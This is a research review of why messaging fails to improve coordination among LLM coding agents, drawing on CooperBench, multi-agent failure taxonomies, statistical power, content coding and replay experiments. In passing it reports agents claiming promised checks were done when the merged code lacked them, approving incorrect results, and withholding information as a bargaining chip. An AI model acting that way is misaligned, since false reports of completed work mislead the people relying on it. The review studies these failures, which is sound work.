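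Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, gave eight models identical messages about a coding task and asked each for its next step. DeepSeek-R1 chose both the right item to work on and the right action 73% of the time. MiniMax-M2.5 chose the right item 61% of the time but got both right only 4% of the time. Models that failed this way chose to read when the action scored as correct was to edit. A careful programmer might read a file before changing it, so the scoring may be too harsh. But the messages were identical, so what the sender said can't explain the gap between the models.

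### Two coding agents with compatible tasks

In these experiments, the researchers knew that the agents' interests did not conflict. The same is true of a much larger test on realistic work, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *CooperBench* gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

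The features often required changes to the same lines, but the researchers had written a joint solution for each set, so they knew the features were compatible. Neither agent could gain by spoiling the other's work, so by the argument above, talk should have helped.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, no messages | Two agents, messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
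| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

Messages made no significant difference to success for any model, although the agents used up to 20% of their steps on them. The steps used on messages probably don't explain this, because Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the limit of 100 steps per agent.

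Messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of changes affect the same stretch of code and the merging program can't combine them. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them, and Claude pairs on 12.3% and 16.7%. But when an ordinary merge failed, Khatua and colleagues tried keeping both agents' versions of the disputed lines, and then had a small model resolve the conflict. These repairs helped the pairs without messages more, because they had more conflicts, and the advantage of messages disappeared. If the experiment had used only ordinary merges, it would have found that messages helped both models.

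### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues explain the remaining failures by distinguishing between agreeing on where to edit and agreeing on what to build. Two agents can avoid a merge conflict by dividing up the lines of a file, but the merged program will work only if they also agree on names, default values and behaviour.

In one task, two agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. The first was adding an option for whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value, and the second an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The first agent said its option should be off by default. The second added both options to its own copy, to avoid a merge conflict, and reported the first agent's option as on by default. Neither noticed the contradiction. Khatua and colleagues write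 that the agents never discussed the default, but they also report that the first agent stated the correct value, which the second didn't use.

The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required agents to specify exact file paths and line numbers and to divide files into sections that didn't overlap, but didn't require them to agree on default values. Khatua and colleagues report that better prompts brought only marginal improvements. A prompt that stressed what to build as strongly as where to edit would still be worth testing.

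To find the causes, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand:

- In 42%, an agent had wrong expectations. Its partner had clearly said what it was doing, but the agent carried on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it as done, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- In 26%, communication was poor. For example, one agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

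These percentages correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs, too few to be confident about the ranking. The agent that forgot its promised check gained nothing by leaving it out, though its broken commitment may look selfish. In another run, an agent warned its partner that they would cause a conflict if they both added the same code. The partner replied that it would add the whole section, including the other agent's part, and its incorrect version ended up in the merged program. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) concludes that the agents' fluency often hid such failures instead of resolving them.

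### Same goals, different arrangements

If conflicting interests had caused the failures, a better way of working together should not have helped much. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* compares several arrangements on the same 50 pairs of features. One agent working alone succeeded on 24 pairs, and two agents that could only exchange messages succeeded on 13. Two agents succeeded on 31 when one led and combined the work and both used a shared task list and a scratchpad for exchanging code. Without the scratchpad, they succeeded on only 15.

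The features were the same throughout, so the large improvement is good evidence that the agents had been failing to combine their work. But the leader was also responsible for delivering both features, so the improvement may not be due to information alone. CooperBench (2026) later reported a smaller advantage on the full set of tasks, where the structured team succeeded on 61% and a single agent on 56%.

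Newer models show a similar pattern. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on two kinds of task. In the first, two requests call for different changes to the same code, but a single solution can satisfy both. For example, one developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while another wants an option to sort it in descending order. In the second, each agent writes one part of the program, and the parts have to fit together.

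| Arrangement | Competing for the same code | Parts that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

Messages alone did little to raise success. When each agent could also read its partner's request, success came close to that of a single agent. This version also told the agents to solve both problems together, so it changed their goals as well as their information. But the rise from 20% to 56% shows that two agents could complete most of the work that one could.

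In 58% of the failures on tasks where the requests competed for the same code, each agent's changes passed their own tests, but no combination of the changes passed both sets. Some pairs agreed on a correct design in their messages and still failed, because they changed variable names or each left the merging to the other. These agents could program competently but lacked the skill to work together, which counts as a competence failure in a coordination task.

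Some of the agents' behaviour could easily pass for rivalry. When they worked in turn and could see the history of earlier edits, the share of handoffs in which they overwrote their predecessor's work rose from 15% to 30%. Transcripts suggest that each agent compared the earlier edits with its own request and took them for failed attempts to carry out that request.

### A Bayesian example

A null result is still evidence, but how much it should raise our confidence that interests conflict depends on how likely each cause was to produce it. Suppose an experimenter considers three causes equally likely before the test. She expects a null result with probability 0.2 if the agents are uncertain about each other, 0.7 if their interests conflict, and 0.8 if they lack competence. The figure for conflict is below 1 because talk often raises cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma.

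She applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each cause's prior probability by the chance of a null result under that cause, then dividing each product by the sum of all three, which is 0.567.

| Cause | Prior probability | Chance of a null result | Product | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic uncertainty | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 12% |
| Incentive conflict | 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 41% |
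| Competence failure | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 47% |

The null result makes uncertainty much less likely, but it raises the probability of conflict only from 33% to 41%, and competence failure is now the most likely cause. If the experimenter had left out competence failure and given uncertainty and conflict equal priors, she would have put the probability of conflict at 0.7/(0.2 + 0.7), or 78%, nearly twice as high.

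She can learn more from a competence check. Suppose agents that lack competence pass it 20% of the time, and all others pass it 90% of the time. If her agents pass, the probability that their interests conflict rises to 65%. If they fail, that probability drops to 10%, and the probability that they lack competence rises to 88%.

These numbers are invented, and real causes can occur together. The example also leaves out distributional conflict, where communication may have no effect only because both agents spoke at once and named different places.

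### Was there really no effect?

Many tests on language models use too few runs to distinguish a useless channel from a very useful one. Suppose a tester runs a task ten times with messages and ten times without, and the agents succeed about half the time in both versions. The standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.25/10 + 0.25/10), or 0.22. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that in each direction, or about 44 percentage points. This result is compatible with messages raising the success rate by 40 points or lowering it by 40.

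The tester needs roughly 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%. With far fewer runs, a null result is likely whatever the cause. If a null result in the Bayesian example has a probability of 0.8 under uncertainty and 0.9 under each of the other two causes, observing it raises the probability of conflict only from 33% to 35%.

Even 50 tasks can be too few to detect a modest difference. In the CooperBench team report, two agents sharing code through the version-control program Git succeeded on 28 tasks, and a single agent succeeded on 24. In the later report, the single agent did better, with 27 successes to 25 on a set of the same size and 56% to 51% on the full set. CooperBench (2026) did not include results from only six pairs in another report because they were too noisy, and described a two-point advantage on 50 pairs as within the noise.

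More data can reveal an effect that a smaller test misses, as Mediratta and colleagues' results show. For Claude, messages produced no significant gain over just knowing about the partner. The researchers also ran six combinations of coding tools and open-weight models on more tasks. Messages raised average success from 19% to 24% where requests competed for the same code, and from 58% to 66% where the parts had to fit together. Both gains were statistically significant in the pooled data.

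A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. To claim that talk had no effect worth caring about, a tester needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that researchers specify the smallest effect that would interest them, then test whether they can reject effects that large or larger. If a tester chooses 10 percentage points, she runs one test against a gain of 10 or more and another against a loss of 10 or more. She can claim equivalence at the 5% level only if she rejects both, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10. If talk has no effect and agents succeed half the time, she needs about 430 runs with talk and as many without to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

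By this standard, the null result for GPT-5 in CooperBench is fairly solid. If we treat the 652 tasks as independent, the 90% interval for the effect of messages on final success runs from about −4 to +4 points. This slightly overstates the precision, because the tasks come from only 34 pools of features and tasks within a pool resemble each other. Still, talk could have had at most a small effect, even though the agents' tasks were compatible. We can use better statistics to establish that talk did not help, but not to find out why it didn't.

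### No room to improve, or two effects that cancel

An experiment can't show the value of talk on tasks that the agents would fail anyway. Qwen3-Instruct completed only 6% of the CooperBench tasks when one agent did everything, so messages could hardly have raised a pair's success rate. This floor effect also makes a weak model look like a good teammate. On a measure that adjusts for task difficulty, Qwen3-Instruct kept 68% of its solo performance when working in pairs, the most of any model, while GPT-5 kept 64%.

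A ceiling effect is the opposite problem. In one of Xie and colleagues' benchmarks, which tests whether a model calls the right software function, the receiving model already scored 98% without a message. A tester can avoid both problems by choosing tasks of medium difficulty. In CooperBench, the gap between one agent and two was largest on such tasks, so better coordination could help most there.

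An average effect near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out. Xie and colleagues used the same pair of Qwen models on several benchmarks, with one model sending the other a short message before it acted.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without a message | Accuracy with a message | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63.3% | 77.5% | +14.2 |
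| RepoBench (completing code) | 64.2% | 83.3% | +19.1 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 13.9% | 13.9% | 0 |
| ToolSandbox (using software tools) | 88.9% | 65.3% | −23.6 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98.0% | 75.0% | −23.0 |

Messages changed the receiving model's accuracy by 14 points or more on four of these five benchmarks, but the average change was only −2.7 points, which alone might suggest that the model did not use the messages. They helped where the receiver lacked useful context and hurt where it could already do well without them. A tester should therefore report results separately for each kind of task, and define those kinds before seeing the data.

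### Checks before interpreting a null result

A tester who has found a well-measured null result can make five checks before blaming the agents' interests.

| Check | How to make it | Likely problem if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Message use | Record whether each agent sent messages and read its partner's before acting. | The channel was open, but nothing useful arrived in time. |
| Comprehension | Ask each agent to state the rules, the payoffs and its partner's plan. | The agents misunderstood the task or each other. |
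| Belief change | Ask how likely the partner is to do its part, before and after talking. | The messages were irrelevant, or the agents did not believe them. |
| Solo baseline | Give one agent all the information and the whole task. | The task was too hard for talk to make a difference. |
| Positive control | Use the same agents and channel in a game where talk is known to help. | The channel, the prompts or the agents' use of messages is at fault. |

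Counting messages doesn't show that agents used them. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often wrote about the right topics but read messages too late or not at all. The tester can replace a real message with one from an unrelated run as a placebo. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) did this with helper messages for multiple-choice questions and found that a message about another question changed fewer answers than the real one. If a failure seems to lie on one side of an exchange, the tester can confirm this by automating that side, as Yadav and colleagues did.

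Messages may also look fine individually but together leave something out. In *CRAFT* (2026), several agents with partial information direct another agent that builds a structure. Successful turns differed from failures in whether the messages together told the builder enough, not in the quality of the individual messages. A comprehension check should therefore test what the receiver knows after reading all the messages.

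A good solo score shows that an agent can do the work alone, but not that two agents can do it together. A single agent never has to explain anything to a partner or combine two sets of changes. In CooperBench, the solo baseline rules out a lack of coding skill as the explanation for much of the gap, so poor teamwork remains a possible cause.

For the positive control, a tester could use Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player stag hunt, with prompts that differ only in the communication channel, provided that the agents don't already choose stag without communicating. Success would show that the channel works and that the agents respond to simple announcements. It would not show that they can agree on the design of a program, so a test of coding agents also needs an easy coding task, such as one where the two agents' parts work together once both use the same function name.

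If the agents pass all five checks and talk still doesn't help, conflicting interests become a more plausible explanation. The tester can then test for this by paying both agents the same amount for the joint result and leaving everything else unchanged. If talk starts to help, opposed interests were probably the obstacle. If talk still doesn't help, the agents may be unable to choose between equally good outcomes. The tester can check this with a correlation device, such as a public coin toss.

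## Can message content show why agents broke down?

A communication test shows whether talk changed the outcome, and the messages can also show what the agents were trying to settle when they failed. If the two farmers spent their call arguing over who should dig the deeper half, a distributional conflict becomes a more likely reason for the uncleared ditch. To use such evidence systematically, researchers sort messages into defined categories that they can count and compare, a method called content coding.

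### Choosing categories and coders

Message categories are useful only if different causes of breakdown would produce different messages. The table gives some examples, each with a second interpretation that a coder has to consider.

| Category | Example | Cause it suggests | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clashing proposals | "Saturday?" "No, Sunday." | no way to select an equilibrium | Each strongly prefers his own day. |
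| Doubt about the partner | "Will you really come?" | strategic uncertainty | He suspects that the other gains by staying at home. |
| Promise, later broken | "I'll be there at eight." | incentive conflict | He came, but couldn't start the pump. |
| Request with no offer in return | "Could you do it this time?" | incentive conflict | He is ill. |
| Threat | "If you don't dig, I won't next year." | incentive conflict | He only wants reassurance. |
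| Disagreement over shares | "Your half is shallower." | distributional conflict | He is looking for an excuse not to dig. |
| Misunderstanding | "I thought you meant the other ditch." | competence failure | He is making an excuse afterwards. |

The coding itself takes five steps.

1. The researcher defines the categories, with examples, before reading the transcripts. She may develop them on a sample that she then sets aside.
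2. She decides whether to code single messages or whole conversations. Wegener (2021), in *How to Analyze Communication Data from Laboratory Experiments*, notes that "okay" may be a promise or empty talk, depending on the question it answers, so coders usually need to see what came before.
3. At least two coders label the messages independently, without knowing how the game ended.
4. She measures how well the coders agree.
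5. She compares the codes with what the agents then did.

Coders who know the outcome can create a false link between messages and success. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and promises are unrelated to success. Coders are sure about 80% of the conversations, and half of those contain a promise. If they label the doubtful 20% as promises when the run succeeded and as something else when it failed, they will find promises in 60% of successes and 40% of failures. Promises will then seem to raise the success rate from 40% to 60%.

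### Measuring agreement

Two coders who label messages at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the share of messages on which two coders agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 messages and look first for promises, then for threats.

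| | Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 40 | 20 (10 each) | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Threats | 2 | 20 (10 each) | 78 | 80% | 79% | 0.05 |

Each coder labels half the messages as promises, so they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of messages. Each labels 12% as threats, so chance agreement is 0.12² + 0.88² = 79%. Raw agreement is the same for both categories, but the coders have hardly any shared idea of what counts as a threat. Wegener recommends a kappa above 0.60, which is classed as "substantial" on a common scale.

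### Paying people to agree

Houser and Xiao (2010), in *Classification of natural language messages using a coordination game*, proposed paying coders to encourage careful classification. Outside evaluators read each message, choose a category, and earn money if their choice matches the most common one. Houser and Xiao compared this method with self-classification and standard content analysis and argued that it has advantages over both, perhaps because of the payment.

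The evaluators are themselves playing a coordination game. They would all earn the full reward if everyone labelled every message a promise, so the method relies on the ordinary meaning of the words to lead them to a better equilibrium. Rewarding agreement rather than accuracy suits a researcher who wants to know how the receiver probably understood a message, but it can't show what the sender meant.

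Having people code the messages is expensive when there are many of them. Wegener therefore trained a commercial text classifier on messages from Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game that people had already sorted into promises and empty talk. The classifier largely reproduced the human labels for other messages from that experiment and for messages from a related one. Wegener leaves messages out of the training set when coders can't agree on a label. This makes sense for training a classifier, but a study of misunderstandings should keep them, because if two careful coders can't tell whether a message is a promise, the receiver may not have known either.

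The categories also have to capture what affects behaviour. If coders in Wang and Houser's experiment had recorded only players' intended actions, they would have missed the attitudes that helped players coordinate.

### Messages between coding agents

Mediratta and colleagues used several kinds of coding to study two agents working on the same program. They first read every failed run of Claude Opus 4.8 in the single-agent and parallel versions, described each failure briefly, and then grouped the descriptions. This approach, called open coding, can reveal unexpected failures, but the resulting categories should be checked on new runs.

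When the two requests competed for the same code, the researchers could classify failures by running tests. They called it a competence failure if an agent's changes failed its own tests, and an integration failure if both sets of changes passed alone but no combination did. "Competence" here means only the ability to program. When a single agent handled both requests, 92% of its failures came from writing something that didn't meet the requirements. Most failures by parallel agents were integration failures, and 98% of those involved a merge conflict. When the parts had to fit together, in 53% of failures the code merged cleanly but the two halves used different names, function signatures or data formats.

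This test-based label can make cooperation look like incompetence. When each agent also read its partner's request, one agent did all the work in 15% of conversations while the other withdrew, and an agent that withdraws fails its own tests when scored alone. In this version, the two agents' changes passed their own tests 56% and 70% of the time, down from 68% and 92% when neither knew about the other, but joint success rose from 16% to 56%.

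The researchers used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to code the messages without showing it how the runs ended. It agreed with a human coder on 90% of a sample of 30 conversations. Kappa was 0.67, which implies that they would have agreed on about 70% by chance alone.

The model labeled agents as discussing the contested code in 88% of conversations and reaching a concrete agreement in 59%. But 61% of the runs with an agreement ended in a merge conflict. In some runs, the agents agreed on a design and then both edited the same function.

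The timing of messages, which a coder can record without making a judgement, explains some of this. Agents read only about two-thirds of the messages, and fewer than a quarter before making their own first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. A coder who finds a clear warning in a transcript therefore has to check whether anyone read it in time.

### Coding actions as well as words

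*CLASHarness* mostly codes what an agent did. Its 600 tasks give an agent contradictory reports from other agents, or competing claims to a file or permission. "Conflict" therefore has a different meaning here from opposed payoffs, and the agent reads logs instead of chatting with the others. Failed checks fall into six modes:

- sending wrong or incomplete messages
- changing files wrongly
- not inspecting the relevant visual evidence
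- not citing the evidence correctly
- leaving out closing actions, such as releasing a lock
- missing a time window, such as the expiry of a permission

Models failed 58–72% of the checks on closing actions and 83–97% of those on time windows. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed about two-thirds of all checks but completed only 28.7% of the tasks, because completing a task requires getting every step right.

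An agent can identify a problem correctly and still not fix it. In one group of scenarios, models succeeded in 28.1% of rounds when they only had to investigate a contradiction, but in 11.0% when they also had to resolve it. Success hardly changed at the same points in control scenarios. The change in success differed by 18 points between the two groups, which is borderline significant (p = 0.052). The share of checks passed fell by only about 8 points, which could be due to chance, so part of the larger drop in success may come from having more steps that all have to succeed. Still, a coder who read only the agents' diagnoses could easily overrate the agents' ability to act on them.

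Action records have the opposite weakness. They show that a lock stayed in place, but not whether the agent forgot it or wanted to keep others out.

### A common list of failures

Many studies of AI agents use MAST, a list of 14 failure modes that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It groups failures into system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that Cemri's team analysed more than 1,600 records from seven systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 87%. The most frequent modes were repeating steps (15.7%), taking actions that didn't match the stated reasoning (13.2%), and not recognising when to stop (12.4%).

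Human coders using the list agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that a model coder agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.77, with 94% accuracy. In that paper's own coding, exact agreement on the main failure in each run was 87.5%.

The list separates some of the causes that matter in a communication test. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which appears to repeat the original study's figures, attributes 32.3% of failures to misalignment between agents. Not asking for clarification accounted for 6.8%, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, and withholding information for 0.8%. Withholding is the code closest to being unwilling to cooperate, but these agents were working on shared tasks, so the low figure is weak evidence about agents with different owners.

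The meaning of a code can also depend on whom the agent works for. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adapts the list of failure modes to agents that work for different people and have private information. It drops some modes, such as losing a shared conversation history, and reinterprets others according to what the agent's principal wanted. For example, an agent that withholds information about its client's price limit may be acting as it should.

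*Ask Your Advisor* points out that some failures between agents can occur only if the agents communicate. An agent without a channel can't ignore a partner's message, so this failure may first appear when a tester adds a channel, even if coordination improves. The tester should compare success with and without talk, and use message codes only to compare runs with the same channel.

Coders can also record what is missing from a conversation. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) coded whether agents in failed runs had left assumptions unconfirmed or questions unasked. One of its 16 themes, moving without confirming the layout, came up 109 times. Such codes help find misunderstandings that neither agent noticed, but they need to be compared with codes from successful runs, where agents may leave just as much unsaid.

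In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, single agents using Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved an incorrect result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Finding this error in a run therefore multiplies the odds that the run failed by 4.7 for Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 1.9 for GPT-OSS-120B.

### Why a code is not a cause

Agents choose their messages, so those who make agreements may differ in other ways from those who don't. Mediratta and colleagues report that runs with an agreement on contested code succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 24% for runs without one. If 59% of ordinary runs reached an agreement, these rates would give an overall success rate of 31%, but the four versions with an ordinary message channel averaged 26%.

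The numbers would be consistent if the 36% success rate for pairs that agreed also included the runs in which agents had read each other's requests. All of those conversations ended in agreement, and 56% of the runs succeeded. Without them, pairs that agreed would have succeeded about 28% of the time, only 4 percentage points more often than pairs that didn't agree. Knowing the partner's request could have caused both the agreement and the success.

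When agents knew both requests, runs in which they assigned the contested code to one agent succeeded 61% of the time (about 25 of 41), compared with 29% (about 2 of 7) for the rest. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Task difficulty could also explain some of the gap, since pairs may find it easier to assign an owner on simpler tasks.

Cooperative messages are also weak evidence of cooperative aims. The program that always announced "stag" and hunted hares would have received the most cooperative message code in every round. When an agent breaks a promise, it may have lied, changed its mind, or tried and failed. Of the failures they read, Khatua and colleagues coded 32% as broken commitments, although the agents had nothing to gain by breaking them. In Mediratta and colleagues' runs, agents often tried to keep their commitments and still failed.

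An agent's private reasoning may not be what drove its action, so it doesn't settle what the agent meant. In its notes, o3 called information a bargaining chip, which shows that it was thinking about trade, but not that this was why it left requests unanswered. The 13.2% rate of mismatches between reasoning and action includes only visible contradictions, so it excludes cases where the stated reason fit the action but didn't cause it.

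Model judges add errors of their own. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that judges with the same inputs and definitions could disagree about why a run had failed. They saw only the final answer and the correct one, so they could miss a failure that was visible only while the system was running. In *CLASHarness*, a judge gave the same verdict all three times in 97.5% of cases, and other models agreed with it closely. But nobody compared the verdicts with human ones, and judges can agree because they share a misunderstanding. The project's findings on closing actions and time windows avoid these judging errors because they rely on exact checks by a program.

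Random labeling errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose half of all conversations contain a promise, and runs succeed 60% of the time with a promise and 40% without one. If a judge mislabels 10% of the conversations in each group, the measured success rates will be 58% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

### Changing a message and replaying the decision

To find out whether a type of message affects behaviour, the experimenter has to decide who receives it. One way is to vary the instructions, as Mediratta and colleagues did when they told some pairs to exchange messages freely and others to treat messages as checkpoints. Where the parts had to fit together, the checkpoint instruction raised the share of runs with an agreement from 57% to 90%.

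Runs with an agreement succeeded more often on these tasks (75% against 57%). If the agreements caused that whole 18-point difference, a 33-point increase in the share of runs with an agreement should raise success by about 6 points. On the shared-file channel, success rose by 8 points, from 63% to 71%. But with only 35 tasks, this rise could easily be due to chance, and the instruction also told agents when to read their messages, which could have helped without any agreement.

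With language models, the experimenter can test a message more directly by replaying a single decision. Lorè and colleagues did this with irrelevant text and relabelled messages, and the same method works for a coded category. Suppose an agent has just read "I'll change the sort function, so leave it alone." The experimenter collects 40 such moments, keeps everything else in each agent's prompt the same, and replays the next edit 25 times with each of several messages. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

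| What the agent reads | Replays in which it leaves the function alone |
|---|---|
| The original promise | 80% |
| The same promise in other words | 78% |
| Nothing, because the promise is deleted | 45% |
| A neutral message of the same length | 50% |
| A promise from another run, about a different function | 52% |

Receiving any message adds about 5 points here, and this promise adds another 30. The reworded version works almost as well, so the exact phrasing matters little. The promise about another function does barely better than the neutral message, which suggests the agent is using the information rather than just responding to a cooperative tone. The experimenter should treat the 40 moments as the sample, not the 1,000 replays of each version, because replays of the same moment resemble each other.

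These results apply to conversations in which an agent chose to make a promise. To learn whether promises would help in other conversations, the experimenter can insert one. An inserted promise is false unless the experimenter also changes the sender's later behaviour to match it, so the test should separately record whether the receiver relied on the promise and whether the pair succeeded.

The experimenter can also delete a promise from the sender's record and replay the sender's later action. If the sender then carries out the plan less often, writing the promise helped hold the sender to it, but if the rate doesn't change, the promise merely reported a plan. Researchers can't delete a promise from a person's memory, so the experiments with people needed undelivered messages or a change of partner.

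Replays can help explain a broken promise too. The experimenter first checks the action log for a failed attempt to keep it. If there was none, she reruns the sender from just after the promise and has it choose right away. A sender that still breaks the promise probably had no working plan to keep it, either because it was deceiving its partner or because it couldn't turn the words into action. If it usually keeps the promise at that point but breaks it after reading later messages, she can delete those messages one at a time to find which ones changed its choice.

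A change in one decision may still not affect the final result, since the partner may repair the damage or another error may spoil the work. To measure the effect on joint success, the experimenter has to restart the run at the altered message and let both agents continue to the end of the task. She should not reuse the later replies from the original run, because they may refer to a promise that is no longer there.
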